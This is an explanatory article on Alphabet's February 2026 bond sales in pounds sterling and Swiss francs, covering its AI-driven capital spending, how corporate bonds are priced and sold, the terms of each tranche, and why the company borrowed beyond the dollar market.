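# Alphabet's first bonds in Swiss francs and sterling, February 2026

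## Why does a company as rich as Alphabet borrow, and how does a bond sale work?

On 10 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, sold its first bonds in pounds sterling and Swiss francs, raising £5.5 billion and CHF 3.055 billion. Each was the largest corporate bond sale its market had seen, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). Alphabet had sold $20 billion of bonds in US dollars the day before. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays the buyer interest on set dates and repays the full loan at the end.

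Alphabet did not appear to need a loan. It had $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities (government bonds and other holdings that it can sell quickly) at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 4 February, the filing with its annual results. Its long-term debt was $46.5 billion, so it could have paid all of that off and had about $80 billion left.

### What the money is for

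Rising capital expenditure explains most of the borrowing. In the same filing, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, up from $91.4 billion in 2025 and $52.5 billion in 2024. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, which at Alphabet are mostly the equipment and buildings used for artificial intelligence. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said about 60% was for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. The computing power goes to search and advertising, to Google DeepMind, which develops the company's most advanced AI models, and to the cloud business, which rents computers to other firms. Cloud customers had signed contracts for $240 billion of services that Alphabet had yet to deliver.

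In 2025, Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash, enough to cover its capital expenditure with $73.3 billion left over. The company spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares and $10.0 billion on dividends.

The same sum for 2026 leaves a shortfall of about $67 billion. Capex at the top of the range would exceed 2025's operating cash flow by about $20 billion, and dividends at the old rate would add $10 billion. Alphabet had also agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32.0 billion, and Intersect, which builds data centres and power supply, for $4.8 billion plus its debts. Another year of share buybacks on the 2025 scale would raise the shortfall to more than $110 billion, which is most of the cash pile. These figures overstate the shortfall, since operating cash flow grew by 31% in 2025 and was likely to grow again, but a second year of growth at that pace would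 bring in only about $52 billion more.

Alphabet also had other payments to make. The *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its 2025 annual report lists $15.6 billion of fines and legal settlements due in the short term, and $58.5 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres. It also lists $149.1 billion of purchase commitments, but many of these are orders for equipment already covered by the capex plan, so adding the full amount to the plan would count that equipment twice.

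Alphabet could have paid for its 2026 spending by emptying its reserves, but it chose to keep them. Ashkenazi told analysts that the company wanted to invest in a way that "maintains a very healthy financial position". Keeping a borrowed dollar in reserve cost only about one cent a year. Alphabet's cash and securities earned $1.2 billion of interest in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 4% a year, while the fixed-rate dollar bonds it sold that November paid 4.92% on average. Alphabet would not have to repay those bonds for 20 years on average.

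Long loans also suit long-lived assets. Ashkenazi pointed out that a data centre building may last 40 years or more, and it seems reasonable to spread its cost over the years in which it earns money. The argument is weaker for servers, which account for the larger share of the spending and wear out or become outdated much sooner.

The other way to raise money is to sell new shares. A new shareholder gets a permanent claim on future profits, while a bondholder gets fixed interest until the bond is repaid. Interest, unlike dividends, also generally reduces a company's taxable profit. And Alphabet had just spent a year retiring shares, which issuing new ones in February would have undone. Within months, however, it was planning a share sale, which it raised from $80 billion to $84.75 billion in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand*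 (2026). Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called it the largest stock offering ever, with $10 billion coming from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. By late October, Alphabet's capex forecast for the year had reached $195 billion to $205 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

The first-quarter accounts show fairly plainly that the February borrowing helped Alphabet spend heavily without running down its cash. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company spent $35.7 billion on capex and $33.6 billion on acquisitions, bought back no shares, and raised $31.4 billion of new debt. Its cash and securities ended the quarter within $3 million of where they had started. Without the new debt, they would have fallen to about $95 billion.

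### One bond, from announcement to settlement

The sterling sale had five tranches, which are bonds of different maturities sold together in one deal. In the legal text attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 13 February, Alphabet promises to repay the shortest tranche, £750 million, on 13 February 2029 and to pay 4.125% interest on it every 13 February until then. That percentage is the coupon, the fixed interest a bond pays each year as a share of its face value. The smallest holding allowed is £100,000, which earns £4,125 in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, when Alphabet also repays the £100,000.

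A bond's coupon is fixed but its price changes, so investors compare bonds by yield. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price paid if they hold the bond to maturity. A buyer who pays less than face value gets a yield above the coupon, because the repayment is more than they paid.

Banks set the yield on a new company bond by adding a spread to a benchmark yield. The spread is the extra return investors want for lending to that company. For sterling bonds, the benchmark is usually the yield on a gilt, a UK government bond. Spreads are small, so traders quote them in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. Alphabet's three-year sterling note carried a spread of 45 basis points over a gilt yielding 3.650%, so the note yielded 4.100%.

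That is slightly below the coupon because the two rates assume different payment schedules. Gilts pay interest twice a year, and dealers quote their yields on that basis, but Alphabet's note pays once a year. Converted to annual payments, 4.100% becomes about 4.14%, just above the coupon, so the price is roughly £99.95 for each £100 of face value.

On £750 million, one basis point is worth £75,000 a year. At a spread of 45 basis points, Alphabet pays about £3.4 million a year more in interest than the British government would on the same amount.

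Most of the work in a bond sale goes into finding that spread. The company first hires banks. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan arranged both the sterling and franc sales, and Barclays, HSBC and NatWest joined them on the sterling one. The banks may then sound out a few investors in private. An investor who agrees to hear confidential details may have to stop trading the company's securities for a while, and many prefer not to hear them, according to *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), guidance on European practice from ICMA, a bond-market trade association. A well-known borrower can often skip this step. Companies that issue bonds frequently can place and price one within a day, according to IOSCO's *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks* (2020), a report by regulators from several countries.

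News of the sterling sale leaked the day before. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Plans Tech’s First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) reported on 9 February, citing an unnamed source, that Alphabet would offer five sterling tranches and might price them the next day.

Once the sale is public, the banks may put out "initial price talk", a tentative spread that can still move in either direction. They then issue formal guidance, after which investors expect any change to narrow the spread. Investors bid for a certain amount of the bond, often stating the lowest spread they will accept. The order book is the total of these bids before the banks price the bond and divide it among investors. According to ICMA's guidance, many banks keep the book open for at least an hour.

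If there are many bids, the banks lower the spread, which traders call tightening, and see which investors stay. The dollar sale on 9 February gives an idea of how much this can save. Euronews (2026) reported that the banks had first expected the 40-year tranche to pay about 1.2 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, and that the figure was heading for about 0.95. On the $1.75 billion that Alphabet borrowed for 40 years, that difference of 0.25 points would save about $4.4 million a year, or $175 million by the time the bond matures.

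GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* reports that investors bid for just under £30 billion of Alphabet's sterling bonds, more than five times the amount on offer. That figure is better read as an upper limit on demand than as a measure of it, because investors have reasons to ask for more bonds than they want. Some expect to receive only a fifth of their order, so they ask for five times as much. Others hope to sell the extra bonds at a profit in the first hours of trading. ICMA's guidance treats inflated orders as a routine nuisance. Banks reduce or reject the orders they distrust, but the remaining total may still be somewhat inflated. The guidance also warns borrowers that inflated orders can tempt them to set too low a spread, after which the bond trades badly.

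Once the order book closes, the company and its banks settle the final size and spread. According to ICMA, a borrower usually knows beforehand how much it wants to borrow, and strong demand seldom changes that amount by much. Alphabet's dollar sale was perhaps an exception, since it reportedly grew from $15 billion to $20 billion after orders passed $100 billion. The banks then propose how to divide the bonds among investors, and the company can amend the list. Investors with a record of holding their bonds tend to receive larger allocations than those known for selling immediately.

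The last step in a bond sale is settlement. Alphabet priced the sterling bonds on 10 February and settled the sale on 13 February, when buyers paid and interest began to accrue. Investors hold the bonds through Euroclear and Clearstream, the clearing houses that record who owns them, and can resell them.

### Separate markets, and Alphabet's bonds before 2026

A company that sells bonds in several currencies goes through this process separately for each one. Each currency has its own interest rates and so its own benchmark. The benchmark is US Treasury bonds for dollars, gilts for sterling, and in some other markets the swap rate, which is the fixed rate that banks will exchange for a floating one. Both the benchmark rate and the spread over it can differ between currencies, even for the same borrower and maturity. On 9 February Alphabet borrowed dollars for three years at 27 basis points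 over Treasuries, with a coupon of 3.700%. A day later it borrowed pounds for three years at 45 basis points over gilts, with a coupon of 4.125%.

British pension funds and insurers want bonds that run for decades, and their demand has made sterling a natural choice for very long-term borrowing, Bloomberg reported. Foreign companies borrow in Swiss francs mainly to reach new lenders, as the American companies Thermo Fisher Scientific and Caterpillar did in 2025. Alphabet registered its sterling bonds with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but not its franc bonds, according to its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb (*Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances*, 2026).

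For most of its history, Alphabet borrowed little, and only in dollars. Alphabet's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2016) describes a typical bond, a $2 billion ten-year issue with a coupon of 1.998%. Investors paid $97.919 for each $100 of face value, which gave them a yield of about 2.23%. That bond fell due in August 2026. When Alphabet sold new ten-year dollar bonds in February of that year, it had to offer a coupon of 4.800%.

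Alphabet's long-term debt was only $10.9 billion at the end of 2024. The company borrowed in two rounds in 2025, and the first, in May, included its first bonds in euros.

| Sale | Amount | Average coupon | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, dollars | $5.0 billion | 4.89% | about 24 years |
| May 2025, euros | €6.75 billion | 3.31% | about 14 years |
| November 2025, dollars | $17.5 billion | 4.92% | about 20 years |
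| November 2025, euros | €6.5 billion | 3.44% | about 16 years |

The November dollar figure includes $500 million of floating-rate bonds, which the averages exclude. The euro coupons are about one and a half percentage points lower than the dollar ones, mostly because interest rates are lower in the euro area and partly because the euro bonds have shorter maturities. The lower coupons don't necessarily make the euro bonds cheaper for Alphabet, since it needs euros to pay the interest and repay the loans.

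About two-fifths of the $37.3 billion that Alphabet raised from bonds in 2025 was in euros. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet was the biggest borrower in the euro bond market in its first year there.

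## What did Alphabet sell in pounds and francs?

Alphabet sold ten bonds on 10 February 2026, five in sterling and five in Swiss francs. It had sold seven dollar tranches the day before, which brought the total to the 17 mentioned in GlobalCapital's *Alphabet searches for debut deals in Swissies and sterling* (2026).

### The sterling bonds

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year | Spread (basis points) | Gilt yield | Bond yield |
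|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £750 million | 4.125% | £30.9 million | 45 | 3.650% | 4.100% |
| 2032 | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | £57.8 million | 55 | about 4.0% | about 4.6% |
| 2041 | £1.25 billion | 5.500% | £68.8 million | 55 | about 4.9% | about 5.4% |
| 2058 | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | £73.4 million | 60 | about 5.2% | about 5.8% |
| 2126 | £1 billion | 6.125% | £61.3 million | 120 | about 4.8% | about 6.0% |

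The yields marked "about" are estimates based on the coupons, assuming that buyers paid face value. Each annual coupon is converted to the half-yearly basis that dealers use for gilts, and subtracting the spread gives the gilt yield. The coupons are all multiples of an eighth of a percentage point, and companies often sell bonds slightly below face value, so the true yields could be about a tenth of a point higher.

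Alphabet owes about £292 million of interest a year on the five tranches until it repays the first in 2029. It puts the average coupon at 5.31% and the average maturity at 31 years. That maturity is not typical of the tranches, because the century bond, £1 billion due in 2126, accounts for most of the average. Without it, the average maturity is about 15 years. Alphabet would pay about £6.1 billion in interest on the century bond over its full life.

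The banks priced the century bond 1.2 percentage points above the UK government bond (gilt) due in October 2073. Bloomberg reported the same spread but wrongly gave the benchmark as ten-year gilts. The British government has no 100-year bond to compare with, so the banks used one with more than 47 years left to run.

The coupon is also too high for the benchmark to have been a ten-year gilt. Judging by the estimates in the table, a ten-year gilt would have yielded roughly 4.4% or 4.5%, between the benchmarks for the 2032 and 2041 notes. Adding the 1.2-point spread gives about 5.7%, well below the 6.125% coupon. On £1 billion, the difference is more than £4 million a year in interest.

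Pricing the century bond against the 2073 gilt also makes it look riskier, compared with the 2058 notes, than its coupon suggests. Its spread is 120 basis points, twice the 60 on the 2058 notes, but its coupon is only a quarter of a point higher. Much of the wider spread makes up for the 2073 gilt yielding less than the benchmark for the 2058 notes. Investors received about £2,500 more a year on each £1 million for lending to Alphabet for another 68 years.

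### The franc bonds

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | CHF 905 million | 0.4270% | CHF 3.9 million |
| 2032 | CHF 700 million | 0.8900% | CHF 6.2 million |
| 2036 | CHF 575 million | 1.2525% | CHF 7.2 million |
| 2041 | CHF 455 million | 1.5823% | CHF 7.2 million |
| 2051 | CHF 420 million | 1.8675% | CHF 7.8 million |

Alphabet pays about CHF 32 million a year in interest on the franc bonds. Their average coupon is 1.06% and their average maturity is 10 years, with the longest bond lasting 25 years. Alphabet borrowed the most in the shortest franc bonds and less as maturities lengthened, whereas the sterling sale was smallest at the short end.

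Some of the franc coupons run to four decimal places, which suggests that the banks set each coupon equal to the yield and sold the bonds at face value. For the sterling bonds, they used round coupons and adjusted the price instead.

Fees and discounts make both the sterling and franc notes slightly more expensive for Alphabet than their coupons imply. Including them, Alphabet puts its annual cost at 4.23% to 6.19% on the sterling notes and 0.52% to 1.90% on the franc notes. They add most to the annual cost of the short bonds, because Alphabet has only three years to spread the upfront cost.

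At February's exchange rates, the franc bonds raised about a third of the money from the two deals but account for less than a tenth of the interest. This comparison leaves out later changes in exchange rates, which could make the francs more or less expensive to repay.

### Two days of selling

At 4:36 p.m. London time on 9 February, Bloomberg Law reported that Alphabet planned to sell bonds in sterling. By 9:45 that evening, Alphabet had completed its $20 billion sale of dollar bonds and was planning its first bond sales in Britain and Switzerland, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). Bloomberg reported the British and Swiss sales at 5:07 p.m. the next day.

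Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the draft sales document for the sterling notes, is dated 10 February. Alphabet left blanks for the amounts, coupons and exact maturities, which it would fill in once the banks had collected orders. It gave only the first two digits of each maturity year, which were 20 for four tranches and 21 for the fifth.

Alphabet could work this fast because it had registered in advance. In April 2025 it filed a shelf registration, a general prospectus covering securities it might sell later, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For each new sale, Alphabet only has to add a supplement with the terms of that deal.

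The three sales were legally separate, so Alphabet could have completed any one of them if the others had failed. The dollar and sterling sales settled on 13 February, and the franc sale settled on 3 March, three weeks after pricing.

Three banks, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, worked on both foreign sales. They were joint global coordinators, the senior role, on the sterling sale. Goldman Sachs could also trade the sterling notes to support their price in the first weeks, known as "stabilising", until 15 March at the latest. In the franc sale, BNP Paribas's Geneva branch represented the five banks that bought the notes from Alphabet to resell to investors, according to Homburger (2026), Alphabet's Swiss law firm. The five were BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and the three banks that also worked on the sterling sale.

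### What the sales were worth in dollars

Press reports put the two sales at between $11.5 billion and about $12 billion, while Alphabet reported $11.1 billion in its accounts for 31 March. The highest figure comes from rounding. Bloomberg put the total for all three currencies at almost $32 billion, and subtracting the $20 billion sale in dollars leaves about $12 billion.

Bloomberg converted the £5.5 billion into $7.5 billion, and Swissinfo's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026) converted the CHF 3.055 billion into $3.95 billion. The sum is $11.45 billion, which rounds to the $11.5 billion in Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). The total for all three currencies was therefore closer to $31.5 billion than to $32 billion.

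The March figure is lower because the dollar had risen.

| | At February's exchange rates | On 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| £5.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.31 billion |
| CHF 3.055 billion | $3.95 billion | $3.83 billion |
| Total | $11.45 billion | $11.14 billion |

Those amounts imply that the pound fell from about $1.36 to $1.33 and the franc from about $1.29 to $1.25. Alphabet had repaid nothing and still owed the same number of pounds and francs. The best figure for the amount it raised is $11.5 billion.

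### Who could buy the bonds

SEC registration let the banks offer the sterling notes to the public in the United States. Registration requires disclosure, but it does not mean the SEC approves the notes. In Britain and the European Economic Area, the banks could offer the notes only to professional investors such as funds, insurers and other banks.

The restriction meant Alphabet did not have to prepare a key information document, the standard summary required for sales to ordinary British savers. Alphabet also relied on an exemption from the British rules on prospectuses. The minimum holding of £100,000, or about $136,000 at the time, would have excluded most individuals anyway.

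Small investors had a better chance of buying the franc notes. Alphabet offered them to the public in Switzerland and placed them privately in some other countries. It sold them under Regulation S, an American rule that exempts sales made outside the United States from registration. The ten-year notes come in units of CHF 5,000, or about $6,500, according to *Alphabet Inc. SF-Notes 2026(26/36)*, a page on the German bond-data site onvista. The Zurich bank Julius Baer noted when selling its own bonds that this is the standard size for a Swiss bond. A CHF 5,000 holding of the shortest franc notes would earn CHF 21.35 a year.

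Alphabet planned to list the sterling notes on the Nasdaq Bond Exchange in the United States. The longest franc notes have been listed on SIX, the Swiss stock exchange, since 27 February, according to SIX's *Fixed Income Market Report* (2026).

New York law governs the sterling notes. Alphabet issued them under an indenture, a master contract for its bonds, that it signed with the Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company in February 2016. As trustee, the trust company represents the bondholders as a group. Alphabet and the trustee can change most terms if the holders of a majority of a tranche agree, but every affected holder must consent before Alphabet can delay repayment, reduce the interest or switch to another currency. Alphabet can later enlarge a tranche by selling more of the same notes without the existing holders' permission.

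Alphabet issued the 2029 notes as a single certificate for the full £750 million, in the name of a Bank of New York company that holds it for the clearing houses Euroclear and Clearstream. Investors therefore do not appear by name in Alphabet's register. Interest passes from Alphabet's paying agent to that company, then to the clearing houses, and then to the banks where investors keep their accounts. An investor who wants to enforce the contract has to work through the same chain in reverse.

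### If Alphabet cannot get pounds

Buyers paid for the sterling notes in pounds, and Alphabet must normally pay interest and principal in pounds. It may pay in dollars if exchange controls or other events beyond its control make sterling unavailable to it, or if public institutions or international banks stop using sterling to settle transactions. It must return to pounds once they are available again. Holders could not treat the dollar payments as a default.

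The same clause covers the bond due in 2126, for which this may seem less remote than for a three-year note. Alphabet would convert each payment at a rate mandated by the US Federal Reserve or, if there were none, at the latest rate published in *The Wall Street Journal*. The contract for the 2029 notes doesn't limit how old that rate can be. Under a literal reading, the newspaper's last rate would still apply even if it had stopped publishing exchange rates.

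In a lawsuit over the sterling bonds, a New York state court would give judgment in sterling and convert it into dollars at the exchange rate on the day it entered the judgment, so an investor would bear any fall in the pound before then. Many other American courts would ordinarily award dollars and might use the exchange rate from a different date.

### Repaying early

Alphabet may repay any of the ten bonds early, but repaying a sterling note would be expensive for most of its life. Until shortly before the note matures, Alphabet must pay a "make-whole" price, which compensates investors for the interest they lose. For the 2029 notes, this price is the greater of the face value and the present value of all remaining payments, discounted at the yield on a comparable gilt plus 10 basis points.

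Suppose that Alphabet redeems the notes in February 2027, just after paying that year's interest, and that comparable gilts yield 3%. An investor with £100,000 of the notes is still due £4,125 in 2028 and £104,125 in 2029. Alphabet would have to pay the value of those payments discounted at 3.1%, which is about £101,960. If the notes still traded at their original spread of 45 basis points, the same holding would be worth about £101,280. Alphabet would therefore pay £680 more than the market price for each £100,000 of notes, which removes most of the reason to refinance when interest rates fall. If gilts yielded 5% instead, the present value would drop to about £98,190, but Alphabet would still owe the full £100,000.

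Alphabet can repay the notes at face value from 13 January 2029, one month before maturity. This gives it time to replace the loan without a penalty.

Alphabet has promised foreign holders that, with some exceptions, it will make up any US tax withheld from their interest. If a change in US tax law would force it to make such payments, it may redeem the whole tranche early at face value, with no make-whole premium. This matters most for the century bond, because its price could rise far above face value if interest rates fell, and tax law could change at any point in its hundred-year term.

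### What Alphabet said it would do with the money

Alphabet says the money is for "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt". The wording is the same for the dollar, sterling and franc sales, and does not mention artificial intelligence or data centres.

Bloomberg presented the bond sales as a way to fund AI. That is a reasonable reading of Alphabet's spending plans, but the bond terms don't require Alphabet to spend the money on AI. It could buy another company or its own shares without breaking its contract with bondholders. Once the proceeds are mixed with Alphabet's other cash, no one can trace what they paid for.

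Alphabet named only one use for the money, repaying debt, and that could take up only a small part of it in the short run. The only bond due within the following year was the $2 billion issue from 2016.

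## Why not raise the whole sum in dollars?

Alphabet could probably have borrowed much more in dollars. Investors ordered more than $100 billion of its dollar bonds on 9 February, among the largest totals for any corporate bond sale, but Alphabet sold only $20 billion and borrowed the other $11.5 billion in pounds and francs the next day. If it had added that amount to the dollar sale, orders would still have been about three times the amount sold.

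That ratio is a high estimate of demand. The $100 billion was the order book "at its peak", according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026), and some of those investors may have dropped out when the banks lowered the spread.

The dollar sale had seven tranches, which Alphabet's lawyers list in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

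| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.700% | $92.5 million |
| 2031 | $3.0 billion | 4.100% | $123.0 million |
| 2033 | $3.0 billion | 4.400% | $132.0 million |
| 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | $204.0 million |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.500% | $82.5 million |
| 2056 | $4.0 billion | 5.650% | $226.0 million |
| 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.750% | $100.6 million |

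Interest on the seven dollar notes comes to about $961 million a year. Their average coupon is 4.80% and their average maturity is about 15 years. The ten-year notes paid 63 basis points more than US Treasury bonds, according to MarketMinute (2026). The three-year notes paid 27 basis points more, and the 40-year notes 95.

### How a borrower can flood its own market

The usual explanation for stopping at $20 billion is that funds limit how much they invest in any one company. For example, a fund with $10 billion of bonds and a 2% limit cannot buy more Alphabet bonds at any spread once it owns $200 million of them. As more funds reach their limits, Alphabet has to sell to less keen investors, who want a higher spread. Every buyer of a tranche gets the same terms, so Alphabet pays the higher rate on the whole tranche.

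The higher spread then lowers the price of bonds that Alphabet has already sold. Few investors will hold an old ten-year bond at a spread of 63 basis points if they can buy a nearly identical new one at 73, so the old bond's price falls until its yield matches. Alphabet loses nothing directly, because its coupons are fixed, but a rise of 10 basis points costs holders of a ten-year bond roughly 0.8% of its price, or about $790,000 on a holding of $100 million. Those investors may well ask for a higher spread next time, and the banks will use the spreads on the old bonds as a guide when they price the next sale.

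Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2025. Between 1 September and 14 November, the spread on Alphabet's existing bonds widened by 10 basis points, Meta's by 15 and Oracle's by 48, according to Bank of America figures in *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025). The big technology companies sold $81 billion of dollar bonds that autumn, and the bank's analysts attributed the wider spreads to this supply.

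Supply can't fully explain why spreads widened, though. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October, Oracle $18 billion in September and Alphabet $17.5 billion in November, according to The Standard's *Alphabets debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026). Oracle and Alphabet sold nearly the same amount, yet Oracle's spread widened almost five times as much. To explain the difference, the same Bank of America analysts pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still pay for their capital expenditure out of operating cash flow and that their bonds had weakened least, The DESK's *BofA* (2025) reported. So investors also worried that some of these companies were borrowing more than they could comfortably repay.

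Borrowing abroad helps only to the extent that dollar investors are nearing the limit of how much Alphabet debt they will hold. A billion dollars' worth of sterling bonds adds as much to the company's debt as a billion dollars of dollar bonds. If investors want a higher spread because Alphabet owes more, they will want it in every currency.

Bonds in sterling and francs also help only if they attract investors who buy few dollar bonds, such as British pension funds that need sterling to pay their pensioners. A global fund that already holds as much Alphabet debt as its limit allows probably can't buy more in pounds or francs either.

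### What $11.5 billion more might have cost

Nobody knows what spread a larger dollar sale would have needed. If, for example, selling the extra $11.5 billion in dollars had widened the spread by 5 basis points on the whole $31.5 billion, Alphabet would have paid about $16 million more in interest each year.

Of the $16 million in extra interest, $10 million would have been on the $20 billion that Alphabet was able to sell at the lower spread anyway. But borrowing another $11.5 billion in dollars would have caused the entire $16 million, which is about 14 basis points of the additional amount. Borrowing abroad would therefore have saved money as long as it cost less than about 14 basis points more than the dollar bonds, including the cost of hedging against exchange rates.

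Bond sales in autumn 2025 allow two rough checks on the 5-point assumption. If $81 billion of bonds from the whole group widened Alphabet's spread by 10 points, another $11.5 billion would proportionally add about 1.4 points, costing $4 million to $5 million a year. If only Alphabet's own $17.5 billion mattered, another $11.5 billion would add about 6.6 points, or $21 million a year. Both estimates are probably too high, because they attribute all of the widening to supply.

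Even the largest of these figures is small for Alphabet. At its planned rate of capital spending for 2026, the company would spend $16 million in about 45 minutes. The saving on a single sale seems a weak reason to take on two more order books, two more groups of banks and a separate set of Swiss documents. The argument is stronger if Alphabet expected to keep borrowing, because a spread that stayed 5 basis points wider would cost $50 million a year on the next $100 billion of dollar bonds.

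The pressure might also have been greater on the longest bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management, in *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), finds the technology companies' preference for very long maturities more interesting than the total they borrow. Alphabet sold $5.75 billion of 30- and 40-year dollar bonds. Its two longest sterling tranches were worth about $3.1 billion, so selling them in dollars instead would have increased that amount by more than half and required dollar investors willing to lend for a century.

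### Everyone else was borrowing too

Alphabet was competing for the same funds' money with the other hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing and AI data centres on the largest scale. The others are usually listed as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Even a fund with room for more Alphabet bonds might have little room left for technology companies as a group.

Forecasters agreed that hyperscalers would sell a lot of bonds in 2026 but disagreed widely on the amount. Morgan Stanley expected them to borrow $400 billion, up from $165 billion in 2025, Bloomberg reported on the day of the sterling and franc sales. Bank of America had predicted in November that the total would hold steady at around $100 billion. It had raised its forecast to $140 billion by March, and that month it raised it again to $175 billion because Amazon had just sold about $54 billion of bonds in dollars and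 euros, according to Quartz (2026).

UBS's forecast covers a wider group, all technology companies selling investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) in the United States. UBS raised it from $300 billion to $360 billion, according to *Alphabet Raises $31.5B Via Swiss Franc and Sterling Bonds*. That would be a fifth of all the investment-grade bonds UBS expected, and a fund that bought new bonds in proportion to supply would put the same share of its money into technology.

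These forecasts are hard to compare because the banks count different bonds. Even their totals for 2025 differ. Morgan Stanley's is $165 billion, while Bank of America's, which covers five companies' US corporate bonds, is $121 billion. Growth rates are a better guide, and Morgan Stanley predicted that borrowing would rise to about 2.4 times its 2025 level.

That estimate was close, and may prove too low. Hyperscalers had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by 17 August, about double the $108 billion they sold in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg data reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026). The Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities counted $228.8 billion from five cloud companies by 8 October, 金融界 reported in *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). The five had not sold more than $50 billion in any year from 2018 to 2024.

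Including the companies that build data centres, the total reached nearly $368 billion by late October, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). The same source puts their share of the year's growth in worldwide bond sales by governments, banks and companies at about a third.

Bank of America's November forecast went wrong because the companies' spending plans kept growing. In January 2026, the rating agency Moody's expected the six largest American hyperscalers to spend $500 billion that year. By June, the consensus estimate for hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $770 billion, equal to all the cash their operations would bring in, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026). The ability to pay for everything out of cash flow had protected Alphabet's spread in 2025, but that ability was disappearing.

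The dollar market did not show signs of strain until months after Alphabet's February sale. In July, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for only about 1.6 times that amount, well below the demand for its previous sale, according to Webull (2026), citing Bloomberg. It was the seventh time in 2026 that a technology company had raised at least $25 billion in one debt sale, more times than in the previous six years combined. In August, investors withdrew a much larger share of their initial orders than before.

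Amazon still raised its $25 billion. But a company planning several more bond sales would rather not reach the limit of what dollar investors will buy, and in February Alphabet had good reason to think it would borrow again.

### Oracle turned investors away

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, addressed the same worry by capping its own dollar bond sale at $25 billion shortly before Alphabet's sales. It received $129 billion of orders. Bloomberg described the cap and Alphabet's use of smaller markets as two ways of calming investors who feared too large a supply of bonds.

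Both companies sold about one dollar of bonds for every five dollars of orders. A cap leaves investors with fewer bonds than they wanted, and some may buy more in the following days, which supports the price. Oracle needed that support more because its spread had widened so far in the autumn. But if Oracle needed more than $25 billion, it would have to raise the rest elsewhere or sell more bonds later, and investors who expected another sale would not be much reassured. Alphabet sold $5 billion less in dollar bonds than Oracle did but raised $6.5 billion more in total that week.

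Investors place orders at a particular spread for a sale of roughly a particular size. Orders of $100 billion show that Alphabet could easily sell $20 billion on the terms it offered, but not what it would have had to pay on $31.5 billion. The two order books are therefore not enough to conclude that both companies were being overcautious.

The course of the dollar sale is slightly better evidence. Alphabet's banks increased its size from $15 billion to $20 billion and still cut the spread on the 40-year notes by about 25 basis points. They could hardly have done both if demand had been close to running out. The cut exaggerates demand, because banks tend to open with a generous spread to attract bids. Still, the sale suggests that Alphabet could have borrowed another few billion dollars that day at very little extra cost.

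Some investors had already said they worried more about frequent bond sales than about the size of any one sale. A portfolio manager told 9fin (2025), a news service for debt investors, that each of these companies could borrow $75 billion to $100 billion in the bond market, but worried that a hyperscaler might return every quarter to sell another $25 billion. Alphabet was getting close to that pace, since its February sale came only three months after its last one.

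Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the London hedge fund Redhedge Asset Management, also saw the foreign sales as preparation for more borrowing. Seminara told Bloomberg that hyperscalers needed so much money they were "testing everything, all the available pockets and appetite". On this view, Alphabet went to London and Zurich partly to learn how much it could raise there, which is easier to do before it urgently needs the money. Seminara expected the other hyperscalers to do the same, and at least Amazon did. By the middle of the year, Amazon had borrowed more in euros and francs than Alphabet had in 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026).

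### Alphabet's own explanation

Alphabet must have planned the dollar, sterling and Swiss franc sales together, rather than turning to pounds and francs because the dollar sale had disappointed. Cleary Gottlieb announced on 9 February that the company might soon sell bonds in pounds and francs, depending on market conditions. News of the sterling sale leaked while the banks were probably still collecting orders for the dollar bonds.

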